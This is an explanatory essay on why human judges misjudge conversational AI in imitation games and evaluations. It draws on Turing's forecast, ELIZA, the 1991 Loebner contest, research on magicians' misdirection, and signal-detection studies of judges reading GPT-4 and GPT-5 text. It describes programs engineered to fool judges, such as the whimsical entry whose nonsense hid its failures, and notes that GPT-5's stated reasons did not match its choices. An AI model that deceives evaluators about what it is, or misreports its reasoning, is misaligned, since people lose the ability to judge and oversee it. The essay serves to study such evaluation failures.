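# How Human Judges Are Fooled in Conversational AI Evaluations: Evidence from the Science of Magic and the Record of Imitation Games

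## Imitation games, human verdicts and the scientific study of conjuring

Many evaluations of conversational AI (programs that answer people in ordinary language) end with a verdict from a human judge. The judge may have to say whether the hidden party in a text conversation is a human or a machine, which of two answers is better, or whether a system is safe enough to rely on. The British mathematician Alan Turing described the first evaluation of this kind in 1950, when no existing program could have taken part. Psychologists have studied spectators at magic shows, who know that a deception is coming and watch for it, but often miss it. Much like these spectators, judges in Turing's game are forewarned and look for signs of deception, but are frequently wrong.

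### Turing's game and his forecast

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to investigate, with a parlour game for three people. An interrogator, who also acts as judge, questions a man (A) and a woman (B) who are out of sight and known only as X and Y. Turing called these hidden players witnesses. Everyone types so that their voices don't identify them, and at the end the interrogator must say which witness is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a wrong answer and may lie, for example about the length of his hair. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, though typing that she is the woman does little good because the man can type the same thing. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine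 took the man's part.

That question already contains a standard, a comparison of error rates with and without a machine in the game, but it specifies no percentage or time limit. Turing gave those later in the paper, in a forecast. He believed that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of 10^9 bits (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. He called this a belief and added that conjectures do no harm as long as everyone can tell them from proved facts.

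People treated Turing's prediction that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time as a standard, so fooling them 30% of the time became the pass mark. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman fooled 33% of the judges in a competition, and claims followed that it had passed the Turing test, as the imitation game is now usually known.

Turing's 30% figure was a prediction of how well machines would do by a certain date, not a standard they had to meet. In the three-party game, a 30% error rate means that the interrogator picks the machine as the human in three games out of ten. An interrogator who guessed at random would do so in about five. Interrogators therefore still catch a machine that just meets the forecast more often than not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the test from the prediction, and treats the percentage, the time allowed and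 the number of exchanges as settings that an experimenter can change.

The contests also did not establish that any program had reached even the level Turing forecast. PC Therapist fooled half its judges in 1991, and Cleverbot did better still at a demonstration in 2011, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that all these trials were too small to support a conclusion about the average interrogator. For example, if a program fools ten judges out of thirty, its true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 19% and 51%. Treating the forecast as a pass mark is also absurd, because it would mean that a machine passed Turing's test in 1991. In that decade, according to the same encyclopedia, a range of not very subtle questions easily exposed every program entered for the main annual contest.

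### ELIZA and the people who talked to it

Between 1964 and 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, the program that did most to shape later thinking about gullible judges. He did not build it for Turing's game, and according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he did not intend to invent the chatbot.

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that scans the typed sentence for keywords and keeps the highest-ranked one. Each keyword has templates that split the sentence into parts, and each template has rules for reassembling the parts into a reply. Given "I am very unhappy these days", a template matches "I am", and a rule inserts the rest as a block into "How long have you been ...". This requires no understanding of unhappiness. If the program finds no keyword, it gives an empty remark such as "Please go on", or sometimes returns to something the user typed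 earlier.

Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who repeats the patient's own words as questions. He chose the role because patients assume that a psychiatrist has a reason for asking even very basic questions. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the reply has some purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum called the knowledge and insight that users found in ELIZA "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

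Users contributed a great deal to the illusion, and some were very hard to convince that no human was typing the replies. Weizenbaum's most famous story, however, is about someone who knew the program was a machine. In 1967 he wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on it, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) traces the versions of this story. By 1976 he was describing "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" after very short exposures to the program. The phenomenon became known as the ELIZA effect, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later defined as people's readiness to read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols produced by computers.

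This is thin evidence, because Weizenbaum published no count of how many users reacted this way and had no comparison group. Berry and Ciston at first wondered whether the secretary and the "young lady" of the published dialogue were composites, though they later became confident that they knew the secretary's name. They also found that the dialogue exists in several versions and shows signs of tidying before publication. There is also a tension in Weizenbaum's account. His 1966 paper opens by saying that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", but IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that users' sense of intimacy survived his explanations.

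Still, the secretary knew what ELIZA was, so if she made a mistake, it was in how she treated it, which is a possibility the contests tend to hide. Nobody at MIT was conducting an interrogation, whereas to do well in Turing's game, a program has to hold up over many trials against someone who knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine and is trying to work out which.

### Did Turing mean to reward deception?

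Because player A wins by causing a wrong identification, many readers think Turing was asking engineers to build machines that fool people. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) rejects this reading and traces it to Weizenbaum. According to Gonçalves, Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn to master language, after critics in 1949 had insisted that none ever would. Weizenbaum was interested in the audience. He titled a 1962 article "How to Make a Computer *Appear* Intelligent", skipped the problem of learning by writing his scripts in advance, and then described the ELIZA experiment as a "striking form of Turing's test". The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest that began in the early 1990s, inherited his approach. PC Therapist, written by a psychology graduate turned programmer, won the first three contests. In 1995, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky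 was so disgusted that he asked Hugh Loebner to revoke his "stupid prize".

The best evidence for this view comes from outside the 1950 paper. In a 1951 lecture, Turing accepted choosing a machine's experiences to speed up its education, but said that arranging them so that the machine automatically grew into a form fixed beforehand would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside. In a 1948 report, he wrote that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. This nearly describes the ELIZA effect, eighteen years before Weizenbaum's paper. Gonçalves infers that Turing knew how easily average interrogators could be fooled, and asked for them partly because he expected experts to make the opposite mistake and stop calling a machine intelligent as soon as they could explain it.

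This is persuasive about Turing's aims but less persuasive as a rule of the game. Gonçalves holds that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass, but that condition is hard to find in the opening sections of the 1950 paper. There Turing admits only digital computers to the game, but he sets no such limit on how people may program them, and he asks whether a computer with enough storage, enough speed and "an appropriate programme" could play A's part satisfactorily. One of his specimen answers also casts doubt on the condition. After a pause of about thirty seconds, it gives the sum of 34957 and 70764 as 105621, which is too low by exactly a hundred. Turing doesn't say who is answering, but from a digital computer the pause and the error would look a lot like a disguise. Gonçalves could reply that Turing expected a taught machine to pick up human fallibility without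 special coaching.

What Turing wanted matters less than one might expect for interpreting the contest results. Organisers admitted programs built to fool judges, so the record from 1991 onward is largely a record of how judges cope with deliberate trickery.

### Three kinds of verdict

Telling humans from machines is only one of the tasks evaluators give judges, and it is no longer the most consequential.

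An identification verdict is a judgment of whether a conversational partner is a human or a machine. These verdicts inform claims about how closely a system imitates people, and decisions about impersonation, such as whether a platform can rely on its users to notice a bot or must require the bot's operator to disclose it.

In a preference verdict, a judge chooses which of the replies shown is better. Developers collect many of these choices, fit a model that predicts them, and train the conversational system to produce replies that the model scores highly. They also use preference votes to compare versions of a product, and public leaderboards use them to rank competing systems. If judges favor an irrelevant feature of an answer, training can teach the system to produce that feature habitually.

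People who rate trust and safety face a harder question, whether a system is honest, harmless or reliable. A safety evaluation is human-judged if such ratings or verdicts determine its result. They inform decisions about whether to release a system and with what restrictions. An organisation may also use them to decide how far its staff can rely on the system's advice.

These verdicts differ in how easily anyone can discover that the judge was wrong. In an imitation game, the organiser knows which witnesses were human, so every error shows up in the results. A preference has no right answer to check against, and a safety rating has one only where somebody has planted a known fault or established the truth by other means. Imitation games remain useful to people who care about safety ratings mainly because they provide the only long record of human verdicts on machines with the right answers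 known. That record may not all apply to safety ratings, since the ELIZA stories suggest that a judge who correctly spots a machine may still trust it too much.

### Method, effect and misdirection

Conjurers distinguish the method of a trick, which is how they do it, from the effect, which is what the spectator experiences. In the French Drop, a coin appears to pass from one hand to the other and then vanish, but it never leaves the first hand. Psychologists have been interested in conjuring since the 1890s, when Alfred Binet worked with two leading magicians. The modern "science of magic" dates from 2008, when two groups of researchers proposed it in print within a week of each other.

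The central concept in the scientific study of conjuring is misdirection, which covers anything that leads the spectator's mind away from the method. Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues (2014) found in *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* that earlier classifications mostly followed the performer's techniques, and proposed classifying misdirection by the mental process it disrupts. To work out a trick, a spectator has to perceive the relevant events, remember them, and reason from them to the method. A magician can interfere with any of these steps.

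Most misdirection of perception works on attention. The magician may influence what people attend to, when they attend, or how much attention they have to spare. For example, people relax just after a joke or a climax, which is a good moment for a secret move, and a volunteer who is busy counting the face cards in a deal has less attention for anything else. Some misdirection of perception doesn't rely on attention, as when the magician turns to block the view of a hand entering a pocket.

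Misdirection of memory relies on forgetting and false reconstruction. Magicians leave time between the method and the effect so that details fade. They also recap the trick inaccurately, for example by saying that the spectator shuffled the cards when the magician did.

A trick that misleads the spectator's reasoning can work even if the spectator sees and remembers everything. The performer may give a false reason for an action, such as reaching into a pocket "to fetch a scarf" in order to leave a coin there. The performer may also exploit an assumption that the audience never examines, such as that a trick begins when the performer announces it, that it has only one possible ending, or that nobody would take so much trouble over something so small. Another method is to suggest a wrong solution. In the Egg Bag trick, the magician pretends to sneak an egg under one arm, and the spectators,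 sure they know where it went, pay little attention to the bag, which has a secret compartment.

Not every kind of misdirection has a counterpart in a chat window. The judge usually has the whole transcript on the screen, so nothing blocks their view, and a five-minute conversation leaves little time to forget. Misdirection of reasoning looks like the closest match, since a judge can read the transcript correctly and still be wrong about what produced it. But Kuhn and colleagues describe reasoning as the branch of their taxonomy with the loosest definitions and the least structure, and they call the taxonomy as a whole far from complete. They also leave out some parts of magic, including forcing, in which the magician steers a spectator's choice, or its outcome, while the choice feels free.

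A taxonomy of this kind classifies techniques, many of them taken from magicians' handbooks. A technique's inclusion is not evidence that it works.

### How much evidence there is

The scientific study of magic has produced fewer experiments than its publicity might suggest. In *Magic and cognition*, De Lucas and Duñabeitia (2026) searched four databases for studies in which people watched, explained or otherwise dealt with magic tricks while researchers measured a cognitive or neural outcome. They found 1,633 records, removed duplicates, screened titles and abstracts, and read the remaining 155 articles in full. Of the 100 they then rejected, 47 contained no original data. The 55 studies that qualified, the earliest from 1995, had a median sample of 50 participants, and 40% came from the United Kingdom.

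The two reviewers also made a preliminary appraisal of quality, with results that vary a good deal by topic.

| Topic | Studies | Higher quality | Moderate concerns | Substantial concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and misdirection | 17 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Visual perception | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| High-level cognition (reasoning, choice, insight) | 15 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Curiosity, surprise and memory | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
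| Neural correlates | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The findings on attention agree best. Several laboratories have found that people can look straight at a secret move and fail to notice it. But five of the seven studies with substantial concerns are also about attention. One can reasonably rely on the general result, which has recurred often, but much less on any single experiment behind it. The studies of reasoning matter more for judges of text, but they are mostly of middling quality and cover a scattered set of questions.

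### The dispute over the science of magic

Some psychologists doubt that there should be a science of magic. Peter Lamont, a historian and psychologist of magic, and his coauthors John Henderson and Tim Smith argued in 2010 that those who called for a scientific theory of magic had not explained how to build one or what use it would be. Psychologists could use tricks in experiments, like any other material, without such a science.

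Geoff Cole and Gustav Kuhn, who ran one of the early experiments together and have since disagreed in print about the field's value, now both accept a fair amount of criticism. They warn against using a trick in an experiment where a standard laboratory task would give better control, and they cite their own early study of a magician's gaze as an example. They defend the more modest claims that tricks can bring some realism into the laboratory and that studying why a trick works has occasionally revealed a perceptual process nobody would otherwise have looked for.

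They also question the idea that magicians, after centuries of practice on live audiences, have a special understanding of the mind. Cole and Millett (2023) tested some of that understanding in *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic*. The handbook advice for performing a French Drop is to look at the empty hand. When the magician in the video did so, 12 of 48 viewers thought the empty hand held the coin; when he looked at the hand that held it, 14 of 48 made the same mistake. Hand movement and a muscular-tension technique recommended by the magician Teller also made no reliable difference.

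There are two reasons for caution about this result. The sleight fooled only 21% of viewers across the first five experiments, because the researchers had filmed it to leave room for doubt and made it less convincing than they intended. A refinement that helps a strong illusion may do nothing for a failing one. The evidence from the gaze and movement experiments was also weak, favouring "no effect" by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.5. Even so, anyone who cites a performer's rule as a fact about perception now bears the burden of proof. Research on forcing similarly finds that magicians predict quite accurately how often a technique will succeed but can be mistaken about why.

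Secrecy also makes conjuring harder to study. Cole has pointed out that magicians increasingly credit subtle psychology for effects they achieve by ordinary means, such as a hidden compartment, so a performer's explanation of a trick may be part of the performance.

Researchers who study AI evaluation can therefore use experimental findings about observers, giving them as much weight as the samples and controls allow, and can treat conjurers' maxims as hypotheses worth testing. But the people in these experiments mostly watched someone handle coins and cards, while a judge reads text, often chooses the questions, and can scroll back. Until someone runs the corresponding experiment with judges and transcripts, even a well-replicated finding about spectators is an analogy when applied to judges.

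## What a judge's verdict measures

Judges in an imitation game may do no better than chance because the machine writes like a human, which is what people tend to conclude. They may also have missed evidence in front of them, as spectators do when they look straight at a conjurer's secret move without noticing it. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of failure. In a failure of encoding, the text holds too little information about its source for any judge to tell human from machine. In a failure of readout, the information is there, but the judge does not use it or uses it wrongly.

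A pass rate cannot separate encoding failures from readout failures, because it only counts the judges' answers. Skill cannot overcome an encoding failure, but training, better tools or a different judge might fix a readout failure. A finding that the judges could not tell the machine from a human may therefore reflect either the machine or the particular judges the organisers recruited.

### How much the text allows

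Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the idea of an encoding failure an exact form. Suppose that a text is equally likely to come from a human or a machine, and that an ideal judge knows how probable every possible text x is under each source. The judge's best policy is to name the source more likely to have produced x. Even this judge makes mistakes wherever both sources could have written the same thing, and the lowest achievable error rate is

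lowest error = ½ (1 − TV), where TV = ½ Σ |P_human(x) − P_machine(x)|

Total variation (TV) measures how far apart the two distributions are. It ranges from 0, where they are identical and every judge performs at chance, to 1, where no text could have come from both sources and perfect identification is possible.

Suppose, using invented figures, that every reply is terse, chatty or formal. Humans write these in the proportions 50%, 40% and 10%, and the machine in the proportions 20%, 40% and 40%. TV is then ½ (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) = 0.3, so the lowest possible error is 35%. The ideal judge says "human" to terse replies and "machine" to formal ones, guesses at the chatty ones, and is right 65% of the time. If real judges were right only 50% of the time on these replies, 15 points of their error would come from failing to use information in the replies, and the other 35 would be unavoidable.

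Nobody knows these distributions for real conversation. Schnell also points out that human writing has no single distribution, since a schoolchild in an exam writes quite differently from a mathematician proving a lemma, and that a model's output changes with its version and prompt. An encoding failure is therefore relative to the particular humans, system and amount of text.

Researchers show that information is present by finding something that can extract it. A single success is enough, but a failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue, nine AI models acting as judges were correct 45% of the time on average, and the best reached 63%, while human judges reached 73%. A researcher who tested only the AI judges would have underestimated how much information the recordings contained.

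### Sensitivity, criterion and simple scores

Signal detection theory applies wherever people must discriminate two types of stimuli, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out its standard formulas. In a two-party game, let H be the share of machine witnesses that judges call machines (the hit rate) and F the share of human witnesses that they call machines (the false-alarm rate). Then

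sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A d' of zero means that judges give the verdict "machine" as often for humans as for machines. The criterion, c, measures how much judges lean toward one answer regardless of the evidence. With H and F defined this way, a positive c means they lean toward "human".

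*BEAGLE* (2026) describes a program that simulates students' work. In a test of the program, 71 people made 852 judgments of whether a piece of work was real. They accepted the simulated work as real 57% of the time and the real work 63% of the time. Their d' was 0.15, close to zero, and their criterion lay 0.24 toward "real". Much of the program's success came from the judges' general tendency to judge work real.

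A leaning can also hide sensitivity. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes an experiment in which 107 of 374 people said they had not noticed an unexpected stimulus. By the usual standard they had been blind to it, but when they had to choose between two options for where it had been, 63.6% chose correctly. Some apparent blindness in the laboratory, and possibly at magic shows, may be caution about claiming to have seen something.

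In a three-party game the judge has to pick one of two witnesses, so a general readiness to say "human" has no outlet. A judge can still favour the witness on the left, but random placement cancels that out on average. The usual score is the win rate:

win rate = games in which the judge picks the machine ÷ all games

If every game ends in a choice, the judges' accuracy is 1 minus the win rate.

Sociologists who use imitation games to study membership of social groups prefer the identification ratio:

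IR = (correct − incorrect) ÷ (correct + incorrect + undecided)

IR runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right. In a Finnish-language game, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, counted a verdict as undecided if the judge gave it the lowest of four confidence ratings. They had 17 correct verdicts, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, so the ratio was (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03. With no undecided verdicts, IR equals 1 minus twice the win rate. A ratio of zero is ambiguous because it can result from 18 confident correct verdicts and 18 confident incorrect ones, or from 36 undecided verdicts. Researchers also differ in how they treat undecided verdicts. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of telling AI teammates from human ones, leaves "not sure" answers out of d'.

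How far to trust a single verdict of "machine" depends on how common machines are, so none of these scores is enough to determine it. Schnell gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct, but if only 1% are AI-written, about 16% of its flags are correct. The same arithmetic applies to a human judge who moves from a contest, where half the witnesses may be machines, to a website where few of the users are.

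### Four ways to score 50%

Suppose 100 judges each talk to a human, another 100 to a new chatbot and another 100 to ELIZA, and each judge says whether the witness was human. The counts below are invented, and "Correct" excludes the ELIZA conversations.

| Situation | Humans judged human | Chatbots judged human | Correct | d' | c | ELIZA judged human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges guess | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50 |
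| Judges say "human" nine times in ten, whatever they read | 90 | 90 | 50% | 0 | 1.28 | 90 |
| Judges are attentive, and the chatbot is truly indistinguishable | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Judges are attentive but rely on a worthless cue | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The headline result is the same each time. The full counts reveal the biased judges, who call nearly everyone human, but not the judges who are guessing. ELIZA is included as a sensitivity check to detect guessing. Competent judges should recognize it as a machine, while guessers take it for a human half the time.

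Testing judges on ELIZA does not help distinguish the bottom two rows. If judges treat spelling mistakes as proof of humanity, and the chatbot makes as many as people do, they will score 50% on the chatbot even if its text differs from human text in a dozen other ways. They will still catch ELIZA, because its replies are so often beside the point. Telling this readout failure from an encoding failure requires a second reader of the same text.

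Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, included a sensitivity check in their definition of passing. GPT-4 would pass only if its pass rate did not differ significantly from 50% and ELIZA's was significantly below 50%. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations and ELIZA in 22%, so they were not simply guessing. But they judged actual humans to be human in 67% of conversations, significantly more often than GPT-4, though the difference was small (d' of about 0.34). In a two-party game, a pass rate near 50% does not by itself mean that judges treat the machine and the humans alike.

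ELIZA is also a very easy check. An eye-movement task in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, shows why this matters. Judges looked at a record of eye movements over a picture and said whether a person or a program had produced it. When the record was one random fixation repeated over and over, they spotted the fake 82% of the time. When the researchers laid the same eye movements over different pictures, accuracy was 50%. A study that used only the first check would have passed judges who could not tell whether the eye movements were related to the picture. A good set of checks should include some systems that are only a little worse than the one being tested.

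### Passing by failing to find a difference

In many experiments, the AI passes if the judges' accuracy is "not significantly different from chance". This is easier to achieve in a smaller experiment.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to imitate one member of their team and asked that person's friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. The judges picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, or 65% (95% confidence interval about 43% to 82%). That does not differ significantly from chance (p = 0.26), but it does not show that the judges were unable to tell the two apart. The researchers said that the study could detect only large effects and treated the figure as suggestive.

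Segersven and Henttonen declared a pass under a rule they had registered in advance. Their ratio of 0.03 came from 36 games with a standard deviation of 0.97, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.36. If every judge had committed to an answer, the top of that range would mean 68% correct, just under the 70% Turing gave for an average interrogator. The data are therefore consistent with both a machine that nobody can detect and one that judges detect about two times in three.

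Small studies can often miss judges who do better than chance. In a study with 36 forced choices, judges must get at least 25 right to score significantly better than chance on a standard two-sided test. Judges whose true accuracy is 65% reach that number only about 36% of the time, so nearly two in three such experiments would "pass" a machine that people can detect. An experimenter needs about 780 games to have an 80% chance of detecting judges who are right 55% of the time.

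Researchers can address this by testing for equivalence directly. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, explains the method. The researcher chooses a margin within which a difference from chance would not matter, then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out performance further above chance than the margin and the other to rule out performance further below it. The researcher has shown that performance is close to chance only if both tests succeed. Alternatively, the researcher can report the smallest margin the data support and let readers decide whether it is small enough. Very large experiments need this too, because with thousands of trials even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

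*BEAGLE* includes such a test, with a margin of 0.3 either side of zero for d'. The program passed narrowly (p = 0.038 for the harder test). A d' of 0.3 corresponds to an unbiased judge who is right about 56% of the time, and whether that is negligible depends on what the verdict is used for. The program would have passed with a margin as small as about 0.29, but would have failed with a margin of 0.25.

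### What human judges missed in GPT-5's answers

An equivalence test can show that a group of judges performs close to chance, but not why. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate encoding from readout, using text from the *Strange Stories* test. Each story describes a short social scene, such as one involving a lie or a misunderstanding, and ends with a question about what a character meant or thought. From answers written by people and GPT models, the researchers kept only those that earned full marks, so that judges could not succeed just by spotting a bad answer. They then made 119 pairs of human and GPT-4 answers and 120 pairs of human and GPT-5 answers.

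They then recruited 3,824 human judges. Each read one story and one pair of answers. Half had to pick the human's answer, and the other half had to pick the AI's. All of them then rated their confidence and explained their choice in writing. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each judged the pairs that contained its own answers.

To measure encoding, the researchers scored every answer on twelve features, including length, typing errors, punctuation and redundancy. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict which of the two answers was human from the differences in their scores. This simple classifier was 98% accurate for GPT-4 and 93% accurate for GPT-5. GPT-5 wrote more like a person than GPT-4 had, but the classifier could still tell its answers from a human's nearly every time.

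The judges' sensitivity was as follows.

| Judge | Answers compared | d' when picking the AI's answer | d' when picking the human's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Human and GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | Human and GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| Humans | Human and GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | Human and GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

How these values convert into percentages depends on which of two conventions psychologists use for choices between two options. Some divide z(H) − z(F) by √2, as in the experiment on inattentional blindness, but Zhao and colleagues leave it undivided. They count "the target came first" as the signal, so a judge who favors neither position and is right with probability p has H = p and F = 1 − p. Then d' = 2z(p), and p = Φ(d'/2), where Φ is the inverse of z. This gives about 65% correct for d' = 0.77 and about 55% for d' = 0.27. The other convention would give 71%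 and 58%.

These conversions are approximate because the researchers calculated d' separately for each pair, from only eight judgments, and corrected for small counts. The correction matters most for GPT-5. It limits d' to about 2.56 even for a judge who makes no errors, so the formula's result of about 85% correct for GPT-5 is probably too low, and the true figure was probably nearer 90%.

A classifier with twelve crude features was right about 93% of the time on text where people were right 55% to 65% of the time. Most of the human shortfall came from failing to use information that was in the text. The judges' own scores support this, because they did worse when asked to pick the human's answer than when asked to pick the AI's. The pairs were the same, and with only two answers on the screen the two tasks are logically equivalent, so the information available cannot explain the difference.

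The researchers also predicted the judges' choices from the same twelve measurements and compared the resulting weights with those of the classifier. They used a scale where 1 means that the judge weighs the evidence as the classifier does and −1 that the judge weighs it the opposite way. Human judges scored 0.78 and 0.70 in the two tasks on the GPT-4 pairs, but only 0.62 and 0.35 on the GPT-5 pairs, where GPT-5 itself scored 0.92 in both tasks. A likely reason is that people kept treating long answers as a sign of AI. This had worked well for GPT-4, whose answers were longer than people's, but GPT-5's were not, and punctuation and typing errors had become better clues. People who often used chatbots were better at picking out GPT-5's answer, but not at picking out the human's.

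GPT-4's score of −1.11 reflects a more unusual readout failure. When asked to pick the human answer, GPT-4 tended to choose the longer one and was wrong well over half the time. Length was the most informative feature, but GPT-4 interpreted it backwards, since the shorter answer was more often the human one.

Finally, Zhao and colleagues compared the judges' explanations with the features that actually predicted their choices, a step they call meta-readout. GPT-5 was a better judge than people were, but its explanations matched its choices less closely, scoring about 0.30 on the same scale. For example, it reported treating greater detail as a sign of AI, but it was more likely to judge detailed answers human. People's explanations fitted their choices better, but not reliably. When they picked out GPT-5's answer, the features they mentioned matched the ones they had used no better than chance.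 Evaluators often ask judges for reasons, and these results suggest those reasons are weak evidence of what produced the verdict.

There are good reasons to interpret the 93% cautiously. Nobody had told GPT-5 to pass as a person, whereas the builder of a contest program would have done so. The classifier had also learned from labelled examples, while each human judge saw one pair and got no feedback. Such differences in training can change whether classifiers or people do better. Zhang and colleagues also found that simple classifiers beat human judges at recognising machine-written image captions, but people did better when the classifier was trained on only the few examples on which they had received feedback.

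### From single answers to conversations

The *Strange Stories* answers were also single pieces of writing, and a conversation might reveal more or less about who wrote it. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) used 557 pairs of transcripts from a three-party imitation game, with a human witness in one transcript of each pair and a machine in the other. The people who had conducted the conversations were right 54.6% of the time. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was right 89.4% of the time using only the witnesses' messages, and the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 77.9% of the time. A classifier that used only word frequencies scored 47%, so the information that distinguished humans from machines was subtler than vocabulary.

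The gap is much the same here, in the kind of text that matters for imitation games, but the comparison is not quite fair to the humans. They had five minutes to run two conversations and think up questions, whereas the software read finished transcripts. The best language models were also newer than the witnesses and may have seen similar output in training. Even the best detector, GPTZero, scored only 59% when the machine was ELIZA, which Claude Opus 4.6 caught every time.

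The evidence in a transcript also depends partly on what the judge thought to ask. Schnell notes that someone reading a finished essay has only the essay to go on, while Turing's interrogator can create new evidence by asking another question. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, judges who read other people's conversations averaged 57% correct, but when judges could question a human and GPT-3.5 themselves, they were right every time. Part of that success came from clues such as response times and the model's habit of announcing that it was an AI, and judges were no longer perfect against a Llama model with its safeguards disabled.

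## Limits on what the judge may ask

Limiting a judge's questions also limits the evidence the judge can create. An encoding failure may then come from the rules of the test rather than the quality of the machine. The organisers of the first Loebner Prize contest deliberately restricted the questions, and one of their referees described how.

### The first Loebner contest

The contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded the prize, and Robert Epstein of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies organised the event. Loebner wrote in *Why a Loebner Prize* that his main purpose was to develop the Turing test, which scientists and philosophers had discussed for decades but no one had taken steps to run.

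A committee spent almost two years planning the contest. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, reports that its members thought no existing program had any chance of passing Turing's test as he had described it, so they wrote two rules to help the programs. The first gave each terminal a single topic, which judges had to keep to. The second barred judges from using "trickery or guile" and required them to "respond naturally, as they would in a conversation with another person". The committee also picked judges with no special knowledge of computing. Discover (1992) described the restricted format as a stopgap, with $1,500 for each year's winner and $100,000 held until computers were ready for unrestricted conversation.

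Six programs entered, on the topics of Burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk, whimsical conversation, dissatisfactions in relationships, and second-grade school subjects. The committee had recruited four human witnesses, but rented computers failed and only two could take part. Cynthia Clay talked about Shakespeare and Lisette Gozo about women's clothing. The repairs took almost two hours and the press had deadlines, so the committee cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven. In the exchanges that Shieber reproduces, the program replied 61 to 85 seconds after the judge's message. If those delays were typical, a judge had time for about six questions at most.

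Ten judges talked to all eight witnesses. On a form, each judge then ranked the terminals by letter from least to most human-like and drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed humans. The average rank alone decided the prize, but the line gave the organisers a verdict of "human" or "machine" on every witness.

Both humans had a higher average rank than any program. PC Therapist, Joseph Weintraub's whimsical conversation entry, ranked highest among the programs, and five of the ten judges classed it as human. Two judges did the same for the program on relationships and one for the program imitating a seven-year-old, making eight such errors in all. Three judges mistook Clay for a machine, at least one of them because the judge thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare.

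A newspaper reported in a headline that a computer had fooled half of the human panel, and Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until the prize committee threatened to sue. But the judges were right in 52 of their 60 verdicts on programs (87%). If the three misjudgments of Clay were the only errors about humans, the judges called 15% of the humans machines, and their d' was about 2.1. For the winner alone, d' was about 1.0, well above the 0.34 that Jones and Bergen's judges achieved against GPT-4. These figures are rough, because a judge who has to rank eight witnesses isn't making eight independent decisions, but even the winner passed for human less often than the humans did.

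### A program that no permitted question could expose

Weintraub's program worked much as ELIZA had a quarter of a century earlier. Judge 10 said it had been a long day and was time for some fun, mentioned the unpleasant weather and asked for a joke. The program replied with a sentence about the weather, apparently triggered by a keyword, then asked why the judge needed to tell it this and repeated one of the judge's own sentences with the pronouns swapped. When the judge accused it of being difficult on purpose and finished with "aren't you?", the program swapped the pronouns again, and its answer ended "trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?"

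Judge 6 did no better. This judge admitted that the question made no sense and added a remark about the whimsy of poets. The program replied "How do you know you can t say you understand the question" and then repeated the remark word for word.

At the press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it later. The referees had discussed that technique the night before, and it broke the rule against trickery. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which also broke the rule.

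The reason was Weintraub's choice of topic, whimsical conversation, which is a style rather than a subject. A program that talks about Burgundy can get facts about Burgundy wrong, but when a program labeled whimsical fails to make sense, the nonsense fits the label. PARRY, an earlier program that imitated a paranoid patient, had benefited from a similar excuse. A judge who kept to the rules could only wait for the program to make mistakes, and those mistakes did not count against it. Shieber called this an artful dodge and thought that Weintraub deserved to win.

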